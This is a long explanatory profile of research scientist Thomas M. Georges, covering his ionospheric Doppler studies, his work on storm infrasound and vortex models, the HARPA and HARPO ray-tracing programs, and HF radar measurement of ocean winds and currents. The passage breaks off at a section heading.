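# Thomas M. Georges: from wave research at NOAA to "Digital Soul"

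## Who is Thomas M. Georges, and how was he trained?

Thomas Martin Georges is an American research scientist who worked at the US Department of Commerce laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, from 1963 to 2000. He studied waves, beginning with radio waves in the upper atmosphere and moving on to the low-pitched sound of storms, sound under the sea, and radar echoes from the ocean surface. In 2003 he published *Digital Soul*, a book for general readers about intelligent machines and human values.

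### Degrees and employers

Thomas M. Georges was born in Los Angeles on August 8, 1938. He took a bachelor's degree at Loyola University of Los Angeles in 1961, a master's at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1963 and a doctorate at the University of Colorado in 1967, "all in engineering". These details come from the fullest account of his education, a paragraph at the end of Jones, Georges and Riley's 1984 paper on underwater sound, *Modeling Acoustic Remote Sensing and the Florida Straits with Ray Tracing*. Neither that paragraph nor his guest page at Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio programme, names the branch of engineering. Electrical engineering is a natural guess, because he went straight into radio research. He started work in Boulder in 1963, so his doctoral studies overlapped with his first four years in the job.

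Calling Georges a physicist or an engineer is mostly a matter of taste. His degrees make him an engineer, but he studied how waves travel through air, water and electrically charged gas, which is physics. R. Michael Jones, his co-author on the 1984 paper, did the same sort of work in the same laboratories with three degrees in physics. Hachette Book Group's *Thomas Georges*, the publisher's page about Georges, uses "former research scientist", which is accurate and fits either description.

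Georges worked for the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, then the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). All three had laboratories in Boulder, and his employer changed mostly because the government reorganized its research there. When he arrived, radio research in Boulder belonged to the Bureau's Central Radio Propagation Laboratory. In 1965 the Commerce Department created the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA) and moved the radio scientists into it, in a new Institute for Telecommunication Sciences and Aeronomy (aeronomy is the study of the upper atmosphere). Georges's first known report, *Numerical Simulation of Ionospheric Wave Interaction Experiments* (1965), was published during this change. Its title page lists the new institute under both ESSA and the Bureau, while a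 page inside still lists the old laboratory among the Bureau's units.

More renaming followed. *More about T. M. Georges*, a library list of his government reports on the Online Books Page, gives the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences as the publisher of one in 1969. NOAA replaced ESSA in 1970, and by 1976 his reports came from its Wave Propagation Laboratory. Jones's biography lists the same three employers in the same order. Another scientist who came to Boulder in 1963 had broadly the same sequence of employers. NOAA's *Curriculum Vitae* for him describes an organisation that "changed its acronym" while he stayed with it.

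By 1984 Georges had written over 45 papers and a book on business and technical writing. Coast to Coast AM credits him with more than 100 publications by the time he retired. The two counts may not be comparable, since "publications" could include technical reports that "papers" excludes. If they are comparable, about half of his output came in the sixteen years before he retired, when he worked mainly on radar and the ocean.

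### The ionosphere, and a first report on heating it by radio

The ionosphere is the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, starting about 60 kilometres up, where sunlight knocks electrons loose from the thin air. These free electrons affect any radio wave that passes through. Physicists divide the ionosphere by height into the D, E and F regions, from lowest to highest. The D region mostly absorbs radio waves. The higher regions can send them back to the ground, which is how high-frequency (HF) radio, between 3 and 30 MHz, reaches past the horizon.

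The height at which a wave turns back depends on its frequency. The simplest case is a wave sent straight up. *Ionospheric Disturbances Produced by Severe Thunderstorms* (Davies and Jones, 1972) gives the rule that, for the most common type of echo, a layer can return a frequency of f megahertz if its electron density reaches 1.24 × 10¹⁰ × f² per cubic metre. For 5 MHz, that is about 310 billion electrons per cubic metre. The "mirror" is therefore the height at which the density first reaches the right value, rather than a solid surface, and it can move.

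Georges's 1965 report dealt with the D region of the ionosphere, which is hard to study because it reflects so little of a radio signal. It started from the Luxembourg effect, discovered in 1933, in which a strong radio signal alters another that crosses the same part of the ionosphere. J. A. Fejer had turned this effect into a measuring technique in 1955. A very powerful transmitter sends a short pulse straight up. Electrons along the way absorb some of its energy and heat up, so they collide more often with air molecules, which changes how strongly the region absorbs and delays other waves. A second, weaker pulse reflects off a higher layer and meets the first pulse on the way back down. It reaches the ground with its strength and phase slightly altered, by an amount that depends on conditions near the height where the pulses met. The experimenter changes that height by changing the delay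 between the pulses.

To turn such measurements into electron densities, one has to know how the electrons heat and cool. Georges used the energy balance

dQ/dt = ν[ε − G(Q − Q₀)],

where Q is the energy of an electron and Q₀ its undisturbed value, ν the rate of collisions, ε the energy an electron gains from the wave between collisions, and G the fraction of its excess energy that it loses at each one. If ν and G were constant, the solution would be a simple exponential rise and fall. They are not constant: both change as the electrons warm up, and the pulse itself changes shape as the warmed air absorbs it. Earlier analysts had mostly ignored these complications.

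Georges used a digital computer for the problem. His program divided the air between 20 and 120 kilometres into steps of one kilometre, and time into steps of 3⅓ microseconds, the time a radio wave takes to cross a kilometre. Starting at the lowest height, it calculated the electrons' energy at each time step and used the result to correct ν and G for the next. When the pulse had passed, the program used its weakened and distorted shape as the input for the next kilometre up and repeated the calculation. At the end it added up the changes along the path of the returning pulse.

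The results showed when the earlier simplifications were accurate enough to use. With a radiated power of 10 million watts, ignoring the distortion of the pulse produced an error of about 0.1 per cent, and holding ν and G constant produced an error of 0.85 per cent. At a billion watts, the errors grew to 6.6 and 20 per cent. Georges also concluded that the technique would work best below about 85 kilometres. He wrote that the laboratory values of G were in "considerable doubt" and thought the theory was probably still too crude for precise experiments. The program's merit was that a better theory could be added without rebuilding it. The ray-tracing programs that he and Jones worked on later also follow a wave through a model atmosphere one small step at a time.

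### How an echo reveals a moving layer

His best-known work of the 1960s used a different property of the ionosphere, its motion. The Doppler shift is the change in a wave's frequency when its source, its reflector or its receiver moves. Suppose a transmitter sends a steady 5 MHz signal straight up and a layer reflects it. At 5 MHz the wavelength is 60 metres. If the layer rises at 30 metres a second, the path up and back grows by 60 metres every second, exactly one wavelength, so the receiver gets one cycle a second fewer than the transmitter sent. The echo is 1 Hz low. In general the size of the shift is

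Δf = 2fv/c,

where f is the radio frequency, v the vertical speed of the layer and c the speed of light. Krishnam Raju, Srirama Rao and colleagues (1981), in *Infrasonic Oscillations in the F2 Region Associated With Severe Thunderstorms*, take the same relation from a later paper by Georges.

A stable reference oscillator makes a shift of one cycle in five million easy to see. Rao (1972), in *Models of Gravity Wave Perturbations of the Neutral Upper Atmosphere*, put the sensitivity of the technique at about 0.1 Hz. At 5 MHz, that corresponds to a layer a couple of hundred kilometres overhead moving at 3 metres a second, roughly a jogging pace. Hoffman (1979), in *A Review of Ionospheric Disturbances Resulting from Some Naturally Occurring Events*, reports that researchers at the University of Hawaii saw shifts of about 1 Hz, as in the example, on a 5 MHz signal after large, distant earthquakes.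 The ground under the sounder had moved by a few millimetres at most, but the resulting pressure wave grew as it climbed into thinner air.

A single sounder records only whether the layer is moving up or down. An observer needs several radio paths with reflection points some distance apart to find out which way a disturbance is travelling. The disturbance appears on each record at a slightly different time, and the delays give its speed and direction.

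### Waves from the north and waves from storms

Kenneth Davies, a colleague of Georges in Boulder, had described a Doppler sounder in 1962 and was using it to study earthquakes and explosions by the middle of the decade. Georges took on the interpretation of the records, which were full of wavelike motions of uncertain origin. In October 1967 his institute published *Ionospheric effects of atmospheric waves*, a 341-page work under his name alone. He received his doctorate the same year, and the work's length and subject would suit a dissertation, though the library catalogue entry does not link it to his degree.

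Some of the motions were large, slow ones that radio scientists call travelling ionospheric disturbances. Crowley (2007), in *Measurement of Ionospheric Wave Parameters Using An HF Doppler System*, describes them as moving corrugations that can seriously affect HF communications and surveillance. In Rao's table of earlier observations, Georges's entry for 1968 lists a medium-scale group slower than 300 metres a second and a very large one that was faster, and gives north as their direction of origin. That agreed with several other observers in the table, who suspected a source in the auroral regions.

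The other motions were much quicker. In November 1965 sounders over Boulder picked up oscillations with a period near three minutes that lasted several days, and Davies suspected that weather was the cause. Their periods fell in an oddly narrow range. According to Davies and Jones, Georges proposed in 1967 that the atmosphere filtered the waves. These were acoustic-gravity waves, which are slow enough for buoyancy as well as air pressure to shape their motion. Sound waves with too long a period cannot travel up through the atmosphere, and those with a short period die out in the thin air near the top. A source that produces many periods at the ground therefore shakes the ionosphere only in a narrow band. The idea held up, and a decade later Hoffman noted that storms make sound over a wide range of periods near the ground, while their power in the ionosphere lies between about 3 and 5.5 minutes.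 He attributed the difference entirely to filtering.

Georges then looked for the source of the three-minute waves. Over the south-central United States, he found that they appeared when severe weather fronts passed through. Davies and Jones call this "a major contribution", and their account of earlier work explains why. Scientists had been reporting links between weather and the ionosphere since the 1920s, but independent workers often failed to reproduce them, and some authors withdrew their claims when more data came in. One well-known correlation, between summer thunderstorms and unusual echoes from the E region, turned out to be two unrelated seasonal patterns.

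Georges, and Davies with D. M. Baker, found a more specific link, in which the storm clouds had to be more than about 12 kilometres tall and within 200 to 250 kilometres of the point beneath the radio reflection. According to Krishnam Raju and colleagues, Georges thought severe weather was necessary for the waves but not sufficient, so many storms had no visible effect above them. Later findings gave the link good support for a subject with so many false starts. Davies and Jones traced waves recorded in Oklahoma in 1970 to particular groups of thunderstorm cells, and the Indian team saw similar oscillations over their own coast in 1979.

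By the summer of 1968 Georges had enough standing in the field to edit the proceedings of a three-day symposium in Boulder, *Acoustic-gravity waves in atmosphere* (1968). The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency was one of the symposium's two sponsors. The military had reason to care about these waves because nuclear explosions also produce them, and anyone hoping to recognise a distant test in a Doppler record had to know how storms and earthquakes appear in one.

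The Earth's magnetic field was a further complication. Moving air drags the charged particles of the F region along with it, but they move easily only along the field lines. Krishnam Raju and colleagues cite Georges's 1968 result that, for a wave travelling straight up, the layer's vertical speed is the air's speed multiplied by sin²I, where I is the angle at which the field dips into the ground. In the central United States, where the dip is about 65 degrees, the layer moves at roughly 80 per cent of the air's speed. At the Indian station, where the dip is 20 degrees, it moves at only 12 per cent, so the same wave would be far harder to see.

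Georges and Hooke (1970), in *Studies in Ionospheric Dynamics*, extended this to waves travelling in any compass direction and found that the response varied greatly with direction. An observer will therefore detect some waves and miss others of equal strength. They also found no significant connection between the motions on HF Doppler records and events in the lower atmosphere, apart from a possible one with certain wind and height patterns at the tropopause, the boundary between the weather layer and the stratosphere. This seems to contradict the storm work, but the most likely explanation is that the two concerned different waves, since the rest of the memorandum is about gravity waves, which are slower than the three-minute oscillations. Davies and Jones confirmed the storm link with observations made that same spring.

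## What did he learn about the sound of storms, and how did he compute the paths of waves?

### Two signals from the same storms

Severe storms produced infrasound, sound too low in frequency for people to hear, as well as the three-minute ripples in the ionosphere. Observers on the ground recorded infrasound with periods of 10 to 40 seconds using microbarographs, instruments that register very small changes in air pressure. *Infrasound from Convective Storms, Part II* (Georges, 1976) describes a storm outbreak in Oklahoma in 1973 that observers in Boulder followed for more than five hours. Six other stations detected it, one as far away as College, Alaska.

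In a 1973 review, Georges examined both sets of observations and concluded that they had a common cause. As Krishnam Raju and colleagues summarise it, the two kinds of wave were the same emission observed in different parts of the acoustic spectrum. This is plausible because the air above a storm passes only waves with periods of a few minutes, so only part of a much broader emission would be detectable in the ionosphere. The review did not explain how a storm makes such sound, and Georges looked for an answer in his 1976 report.

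Any explanation of the sound had to account for its power and its link with tornadoes. Georges estimated from the recordings that the strongest storms radiated 10⁸ to 10⁹ watts over the whole band, or about 3 × 10⁷ watts if the sound was confined to a narrow range of frequencies. Over one storm season, observers in Boulder traced infrasound to 86 storms, and 45 of these produced a confirmed tornado or funnel cloud, although storms that produced one were a small fraction of all those in the Midwest that season. Georges thought the true share might be higher, since people miss tornadoes at night and in empty country. That is fair, but people would also miss tornadoes in storms that emitted no infrasound.

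### Heat, turbulence, lightning

Colleagues kept asking Georges whether he had considered some particular mechanism for storm sound, usually implying that it was the obvious one. He decided to group all the candidates into five families and compare them on realism, power and frequency.

The simplest explanation is that water vapour condensing in a cloud heats the air, which expands. Georges considered a storm that drops 5 centimetres of rain on an area 10 kilometres square. The condensation releases about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, and a little under a third of that goes into expansion, which adds about 75 cubic kilometres to the storm's volume in about 1,000 seconds. If the growth fluctuated with a period of 30 seconds, it could radiate 7 × 10¹⁰ watts, far more than necessary. But the whole storm would have to fluctuate in step. Sound with a 30-second period has a wavelength of about 10 kilometres,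 the width of the storm, so a full cycle would pass before a change on one side could reach the other. A pulsing updraught has the same problem, even though fluctuations of 0.08 to 0.25 metres a second would supply the power. Georges knew of no evidence for such coordination, and without it a growing storm emits one long pulse rather than a train of waves.

Turbulence would produce the sound from many unrelated eddies, with no need for coordination among them. For a cube 10 kilometres on a side, the standard formula gives 3.8 × 10⁸ watts with gusts of about 34 metres a second, which is enough, but less than a million watts with gusts of 10 metres a second. The frequencies are a bigger problem. The largest eddies radiate most strongly, at periods of 20 to 30 minutes. The power density then falls as the frequency to the power −7/2, so at 30 seconds it is less than a millionth of its value at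 30 minutes. Georges called turbulence "probably inadequate" but did not rule it out, because this decline might begin only at much higher frequencies. Many recordings also contained long runs of regular cycles, which a random source would not produce.

Lightning has the opposite problem, because it is too abrupt. Measurements of thunder showed very little energy below 1 Hz. Thin air at 100 kilometres or more could stretch a pulse of thunder to perhaps 13 to 17 times its length before the wave bent back to the ground, but that path would weaken a 10 Hz wave by over 1,100 decibels. Only thunder that was already at about 1 Hz or below could survive it. Observers had also recorded the infrasound within 300 kilometres of storms, too close for a wave to have taken that path.

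A. J. Dessler had proposed a subtler electrical source. Charged droplets in a cloud repel one another and leave a region of slightly low pressure, which collapses when lightning removes the charge. For a region 5 kilometres in radius, the collapse would produce a pulse about 30 seconds long, which is in the right range. Georges calculated that a storm would need one such collapse every 1 to 10 seconds to match the observed power, but the waves would then have a period of 1 to 10 seconds instead of 30. Recordings from nearby storms also showed no separate pulses.

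Theories that lightning causes the infrasound were the easiest to test directly, because lightning also emits radio waves. Beasley, Georges and Evans recorded the direction and rate of both signals at Boulder during the 1972 storm season (*Infrasound from convective storms*, 1976). Fewer than half of the infrasound events agreed with the radio bursts in time and direction, and coincidence could explain those that did. The infrasound also seemed to come from an earlier stage of a storm's growth than lightning usually does, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the lightning comes first.

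The fifth family was heat-driven oscillation, the process behind "singing flames" and some destructive vibrations in rocket engines. A sound wave grows if the heat source adds heat when the wave compresses the air. In a cloud, droplets evaporate and cool the air as it warms, and vapour condenses and warms the air as it cools. This damps the wave, so Georges dropped the idea.

### The vortex pair

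That left rotating air, the fourth family on his list. In one version, the storm is an obstacle in the wind and sheds eddies, as a telephone wire does when it hums. The power is about right, but an obstacle 10 kilometres wide in a wind of 50 metres a second sheds eddies every 1,000 seconds. To produce a 20-second period, the obstacle would have to be under 200 metres wide.

The version he preferred has two parallel vortices, spinning in the same direction, that circle each other. The pair looks the same after half a turn, so the surrounding air feels two pushes in each rotation, and the sound has twice the frequency of the rotation. Using a theory that Alan Powell had published in 1964, Georges obtained

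P = (16ρ / 15πc⁵) l²u⁸ and f = u / πr,

where P is the radiated power, ρ the density of the air, c the speed of sound, l the length of the vortices, u the speed at which they circle, r the distance of each from the midpoint, and f the frequency of the sound. In ordinary air, with metres, seconds and watts, the factor in brackets is 8.97 × 10⁻¹⁴.

For vortices 3 kilometres long that circle at 50 metres a second, l² is 9 × 10⁶ and u⁸ is 3.9 × 10¹³, so the power is about 3.2 × 10⁷ watts, very close to his narrow-band estimate. For a period of 30 seconds, r must be 50 × 30/π, or about 480 metres, which puts the vortices a little under a kilometre apart. For the 200-second waves in the ionosphere, they must be more than 6 kilometres apart.

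Because the radiated power varies as the eighth power of the speed, errors in the power estimate have little effect on the required speed. If the true power were ten times greater, the speed would have to rise by only a third. Slower pairs radiate much less, and at 25 metres a second the same pair would radiate 1/256 as much.

Speed and spacing can both vary freely, and together they set the power and the period, so some pair of values will always match the recordings. The fit therefore has to be tested by checking whether such pairs occur in storms. Georges thought 50 metres a second "a little high" but close to motions that others had reported in the most severe storms. In one tornado of April 1974, as many as seven small vortices had circled a common centre at 25 to 55 metres a second. But that system was only 300 metres across, and successive vortices passed a given point every 3 to 10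 seconds. Radar had shown eddies several kilometres wide inside storms, but there were almost no measurements on scales below a kilometre, where the 30-second sound should originate.

Georges called the vortex model "most likely" and suggested that the source was the tornado cyclone, a rotating column perhaps 5 kilometres wide inside the storm. The timing supported this, since radar showed these columns forming up to an hour before a tornado touched the ground, and in a 1975 study of storm warning he and G. E. Greene had found that infrasound often preceded tornadoes by up to an hour. His explanation also included turbulence. A storm with one dominant vortex pair would emit a nearly pure tone, while a storm with many would produce something close to random noise, and both kinds of signal occur.

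He tested the idea on dust devils, which are easier to reach than other vortices. By his formulas, existing microphones should have detected one, but he found no sound that he could clearly attribute to the several large dust devils that passed near the instruments. He blamed man-made interference, insensitive equipment and the small number of dust devils, any of which could explain the result. Still, this was the only direct test of the vortex model that he reported, and it did not support the model.

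### What later work made of it

The test Georges most wanted was to record a storm's infrasound while watching it with Doppler radar, which measures the speed of moving air and rain. Nearly twenty years passed before this happened, partly because funding for the low-frequency work ran out. *Low-Frequency Atmospheric Acoustic Energy Associated with Vortices Produced by Thunderstorms* (Bedard, 2005) describes a storm near Greeley, Colorado, on 7 June 1995. Radar followed a rotating region as it descended for about half an hour and became a tornado, and the direction of the infrasound followed the same trend. Alfred Bedard, who wrote a general article on infrasound with Georges in 2000, later found over 100 cases in which infrasound matched a reported tornado or funnel in time and direction.

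This is good evidence that vortices emit infrasound, but the sound differs from what the 1970s network recorded. Bedard's signals were near 1 Hz, and the network could not record anything above 0.5 Hz. He explains his signals by a vortex whose core swells and shrinks, not by two vortices circling each other. Looking back, Bedard thinks it unlikely that the network's much lower-frequency waves had any direct connection with tornado formation. Their wavelengths ran from 3 to 30 kilometres, which is strong evidence against a tornado funnel as the source. It is weaker evidence against Georges's proposal, which put the source in the much wider tornado cyclone and did not require a tornado.

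Akhalkatsi, Gogoberidze and Morrison (2004) defended turbulence as a source in *Infrasound generation by turbulent convection*. They considered the slower waves still unexplained and added warm and cool patches of air to the turbulent model. With temperature differences of 10 degrees and gusts of 10 metres a second, their formulas make the new source about one and a half times as strong as the ordinary turbulent one. This helps explain the waves' power, but does much less to explain the regular wave trains that had turned Georges against turbulence.

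Whether these sounds can be used to warn people of tornadoes is doubtful. ScienceBlog's *Decoding tornadoes infrasound waves* (2018) reports that Brian Elbing of Oklahoma State University was collecting tornado recordings with three infrasound microphones and hoped to reduce false alarms. But when Brice Coffer and his colleagues simulated storms that did and did not produce tornadoes, they found no pressure signal unique to the storms that did, according to a news item from the American Institute of Physics. If that holds for real storms, the signal that Georges and Greene reported an hour ahead of tornadoes may be a sign of severe storms in general, which forecasters can already see on radar.

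### Following a wave through the air

Wind and temperature bend infrasound on its way to a microphone, so its direction of arrival may not point straight back to the storm. Ray tracing deals with this by computing the path that the wave took. The programs that Georges worked on used a pair of equations that William Rowan Hamilton devised in the nineteenth century for moving bodies:

dr/dτ = ∂H/∂k and dk/dτ = −∂H/∂r.

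Here r is the wave's position, and k is the wave vector, an arrow that points the way the crests advance and is longer for shorter waves. τ marks progress along the path. H relates frequency to wavelength at each place and stays constant along the path. The first equation gives how r changes along the path, and the second gives how k changes.

For sound in still air, H can be the speed of sound times the length of k, and τ is then time. The equations reduce to two rules. The wave moves along k at the speed of sound, and k turns towards the side where sound is slower. Suppose the speed of sound falls by 4 metres a second for each kilometre of height, roughly as it does in the lower atmosphere. A wave that sets out horizontally covers 340 metres in the first second and tilts upward by about a quarter of a degree. The program then looks up the speed of sound at the new position and repeats the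 calculation. After 10 kilometres the wave is climbing at nearly 7 degrees, so a listener on the ground may hear nothing.

For *A Program for Calculating Three-Dimensional Acoustic-Gravity Ray Paths in the Atmosphere*, Georges (1971) adapted a program for radio waves in the ionosphere that R. Michael Jones had worked on for about seven years. Georges kept at least half of it. His main change was to replace the radio formulas with a version of H for acoustic-gravity waves that also allowed for wind. Six equations tracked the three coordinates of position and the three components of k, and a seventh added up the Doppler shift. Users supplied their data on punched cards, one number to a card, and had to specify whether they wanted a sound wave or a gravity wave, because the same k could belong to either. They could also set the error they would tolerate. The program adjusted its steps to stay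 within that limit, so greater accuracy took more computer time.

Georges noted in 1971 that the program should work for the ocean with little modification. Jones, Jack Riley and Georges first wrote a more general program for the atmosphere, which they described in *A versatile three-dimensional Hamiltonian ray-tracing computer program for acoustic waves* (1982). The manual *HARPA* (1986) describes its successor for the atmosphere, which covers sound above irregular terrain, and *HARPO* (1986) describes its successor for the ocean, which covers sound above an irregular sea floor. The user of HARPO writes formulas for the currents, the speed of sound and the depth of the bottom, and the program computes the paths of the sound.

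### Sound across the Florida Straits

The 1984 paper on the Florida Straits shows what HARPO was for. Oceanographers wanted a routine way to monitor the heat that the Florida Current carries into the North Atlantic. One proposal was to send pulses of sound across the channel and time them, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Experiments at sea are expensive, so Jones and colleagues simulated one first.

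They put a source on the sea floor about 4.5 kilometres from the shore and a receiver on the floor at 26.5 kilometres, where a real hydrophone lay. Sound launched at a low angle stayed near the bottom and bounced many times. Sound launched more steeply rose close to the surface or reflected from it, and generally arrived first. A single pulse reached the receiver as a series of pulses, each of which had travelled through the water up to a different height. In principle one could find the average temperature of the lowest layer from the pulses that stayed near the bottom, then work upward layer by layer.

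The equipment could separate pulses only if they arrived at least 9 milliseconds apart. In the simulation, many of the pulses that stayed near the bottom arrived closer together than that, so working out the details of temperature there would require very sophisticated analysis. The pulses that reflected repeatedly from the surface were far enough apart, and they also passed through the core of the current, which was more important for measuring heat. But each reflection might weaken the signal, and the simulation could not show whether the scheme would work.

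The paper also showed that building the sea floor from straight segments, as many programs of the time did, can add false detail to the results. Jones and colleagues drew one such floor twice, once with the corners rounded over a kilometre and once with them rounded over only 10 metres, which is practically sharp. They then changed the launch angle by a twentieth of a degree at a time. The distance that the sound reached after a given number of bounces changed smoothly with the rounded floor but jumped with the sharp one, because a ray that landed just before a sharp corner bounced off at a different angle from one that landed just after it. The real sea floor generally has no such corners, so the jumps came from the model. They also spoiled the estimates of loudness, which depend on how closely neighbouring rays bunch together.

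Travel times were nearly the same for both floors at distances up to about 15 kilometres. The authors therefore suggested using arrival times to infer the temperature of the water, and loudness to infer the shape of the bottom. They advised starting with a simple model and adding complications one at a time, because otherwise one can't tell which feature of the sea causes which feature of the signal.

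### Later uses

In *Simulating ocean acoustic tomography measurements with Hamiltonian ray tracing*, Georges, Jones and Riley (1986) applied the method to the larger problem of mapping the ocean's interior from travel times along a network of paths. Others then used the programs. In *Hamiltonian 3-D Ray Tracing in the Oceanic Waveguide on the Ellipsoidal Earth*, Dworski and Mercer (1990) replaced HARPO's spherical Earth with a slightly flattened one so that they could follow sound over very long distances.

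Research with HARPA eventually returned to tornadoes. In *Infrasonic Atmospheric Propagation Studies Using a 3-D Ray Trace Model*, Jones, Gu and Bedard updated the program for newer computers to help plan a network of infrasound stations. In July 2003, a station at Pueblo had detected a Colorado fire from 175 kilometres away, but another station only 30 kilometres from the fire had not. They modelled this case with a low-level wind blowing towards Pueblo, and the computed paths bent down to the ground on that side and up over the nearer station. For storms, they found that sound reached the ground within about 20 kilometres of the source in all conditions. Beyond that, there was often a silent zone that could extend past 200 kilometres, so a station may miss a storm because it is in that zone.

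An errata sheet for the HARPA manual is dated 3 August 2009, nine years after Georges retired. The underlying method is still in use. In *Effects of Ray-Tracing on Apparent Initial Directivity of Rocket Noise Measurements*, Carlston (2026) applied Hamilton's equations to rocket launches in California and found that bending changed the sound's apparent launch angle by an average of 2.58 degrees, even within 15 kilometres of the pad.

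## How did he use military radars to map the ocean?

Over-the-horizon radar bounces HF signals off the ionosphere to reach targets thousands of kilometres away. Armed forces built such radars to watch for aircraft and ships. The sea also returns an echo, which military operators discarded as clutter. From the late 1970s until he retired, Georges worked on using that echo to measure winds, waves and currents.

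### What the sea echo contains

British air-defence operators first noticed radar echoes from the sea during the Second World War. Barrick (1978) recounts in *HF Radio Oceanography* that the scientist D. D. Crombie explained them in 1955. Crombie found that the frequencies in the echo formed two sharp peaks, one a little above the transmitted frequency and one a little below, as if the radar were tracking one object approaching and another receding at the same speed. He worked out that the echoes came from trains of sea waves exactly half as long as the radio waves.

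The sea has waves of many lengths running in every direction, and the radio echoes from successive crests usually arrive out of step and cancel. But when the crests are half a radio wavelength apart, the round trip to each crest is exactly one wavelength longer than to the crest before it, so the echoes arrive in step and add up. Physicists call this Bragg scatter.

The length of a wave in deep water fixes its speed, so the Doppler shift of these echoes is predictable. The speed is

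v = √(gL/2π),

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the distance between crests. Take a radar at 15 MHz and, for simplicity, a horizontal beam. The radio wavelength is 20 metres, so the matching sea waves are 10 metres long and move at about 3.95 metres a second. The shift is twice that speed divided by the radio wavelength, or about 0.395 Hz, upward for approaching waves and downward for receding ones. If the water itself flows towards the radar at 1 metre a second, it carries both sets of waves with it and raises both peaks by 0.1 Hz. That extra shift measures the current.

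The relative strength of the peaks gives the wind direction. Waves this short tend to follow the wind, so a wind blowing towards the radar makes the upper peak stronger. Pairs of waves acting together produce a fainter echo around the peaks, and scientists can estimate wave height from it.

One radar measures only how fast a current moves along its beam. A reading of 0.5 metres a second could come from a current flowing at that speed directly along the beam, or from one flowing at 1 metre a second at 60 degrees to either side of it. A second radar measuring the same water from another direction makes it possible to work out the current's actual speed and direction, because only one combination fits both readings.

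### Waves measured from California

Georges's early tests used the Wide Aperture Research Facility, a radar that the research institute SRI International ran in central California. Maresca and Georges (1980), in *Measuring rms wave height and the scalar ocean wave spectrum*, pointed it at the Pacific near a NOAA buoy while a cold front passed. The wind-driven waves at the buoy doubled in height within six hours. Two radar estimates based on the fainter echo were within 7 and 17 per cent of the buoy's measurements, and a second method, fitting a model of the waves to the whole echo, came within 7 per cent. These are good results for an instrument with a range of 3,000 kilometres, but a few comparisons at a single buoy are not much evidence.

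Joseph Maresca also used the radar to study hurricanes. In *HF Skywave Radar Measurement of Hurricane Winds and Waves*, he and Carlson describe measuring Anita and Babe, two 1977 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, from more than 3,000 kilometres away. They mapped wind directions as the data came in and used the maps to estimate each storm's position.

### A mirror that moves

The ionospheric Doppler shifts that Georges had studied in the 1960s now distorted the radar's sea echoes, because the signal reflects off the moving ionosphere on its way to the sea and again on its way back. Jones, Georges and Riley measured this distortion in *Measured Ionospheric Distortion of HF Ground-Backscatter Spectra* (1986). On 17 October 1980, they pointed the California radar at land near Albuquerque, New Mexico, for about 25 minutes. Land does not move, so any Doppler shift in its echo had to come from the ionosphere.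 They also tried to use a transponder, a device that returns the signal from a known point, but received nothing usable.

They found that average shifts of about 0.3 Hz were common and that the shift changed within a few kilometres and a few minutes. At 18 MHz, close to the frequency they used, a current of 1 metre a second produces a shift of only 0.12 Hz. A 0.3 Hz shift from the ionosphere could therefore look like a current of 2.5 metres a second, and the sea echo alone cannot distinguish the two. The ionosphere also smeared the peaks, which in their data would by itself have caused wave-height errors of 20 per cent or more. The close agreement of 1980 was therefore probably due in part to a steady ionosphere.

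Some researchers had corrected for the shift by subtracting the shift they found in echoes from nearby land. Jones and colleagues wrote that such procedures "must be questioned", because the shift varied too much over a few tens of kilometres. They acknowledged that the correction might work with lower, steadier layers of the ionosphere and land close by.

A decade later Georges used the correction himself, along with methods that exploited the fact that the ionosphere changes in minutes, while a large ocean current may keep its shape for days. As a rough illustration, if the false currents of 2.5 metres a second were random, averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the error to about 25 centimetres a second. At five minutes a reading, that would take a little over eight hours.

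### The case for the Air Force's radars

The US Air Force had the largest radars of this kind. *AN/FPS-118 Over-The-Horizon-Backscatter (OTH-B) Radar*, a 1999 page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes six radars of a million watts each, three in Maine and three on the West Coast. The Air Force had spent 25 years and $1.5 billion developing them to warn of Soviet bombers. After the Cold War ended, it mothballed the western radars within months of deploying them and used the ones in Maine to watch for drug smugglers.

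Thome and Georges (1991), in *An Opportunity for Large-Area Oceanographic and Meteorological Monitoring Using Over-the-Horizon Defense Radars*, proposed adding ocean monitoring to the work of military radars at "modest incremental cost". As an example, they gave a map of wind direction over the Caribbean made with a Navy radar. Tracking aircraft and monitoring the ocean differ largely in how long the radar must collect echoes. Aircraft are fast, so the Air Force system needed to collect an echo for only 0.7 to 20.5 seconds, according to FAS. A 20-second record cannot separate frequencies closer together than about 0.05 Hz, but it can separate two peaks 0.8 Hz apart well enough to compare them, so measuring wind direction takes almost no extra time. Thome and Georges noted that measuring wave height requires collecting echoes for longer.

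In 1991 NOAA asked the Air Force for permission to examine the part of its radar echoes that it discarded. Georges's main partner in this work was Jack Harlan, a NOAA colleague. *Tracking Hurricane Claudette with the U.S. Air Force OTH-B radar* (1992) describes how the Maine radar followed the storm for three days from 2,400 kilometres away, using the direction of waves 7 metres long. *Ocean-monitoring tests with the U.S. Air Force over-the-horizon radars* (Georges and Harlan, 1993) reports maps of wind direction over areas as large as 20 million square kilometres, about twice the size of the United States. *Ocean surface wind directions measured by the Air Force over-the-horizon radar* (Georges, Harlan and colleagues, 1995) covers the 1994 hurricane season. NOAA developed a system for sending the wind data to the National Hurricane Center.

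While the radars faced closure, Georges and Harlan (1994) argued in *New horizons for over-the-horizon radar?*, an article in a magazine for antenna engineers, that science could benefit from the $1.5 billion already spent. The six radars together could cover about 90 million square kilometres of open ocean, where weather instruments are scarce. Georges and Harlan saw opportunities for "anyone who can afford to operate and maintain them", but that condition was the weak point of their case. FAS puts the extra cost of environmental work with the eastern radars at $1 million to $1.5 million a year, which is very little for a system of this size, but this figure assumes that somebody else pays to keep the radars running.

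In 1994 Congress directed the Air Force to operate its eastern over-the-horizon radar system at least 40 hours a week against drug smuggling, and to cooperate with agencies that wanted to use it for environmental monitoring. Georges followed the article with a report for NOAA, *Costs and benefits of using the Air Force over-the-horizon radar system* (1995).

### Currents from two Navy radars

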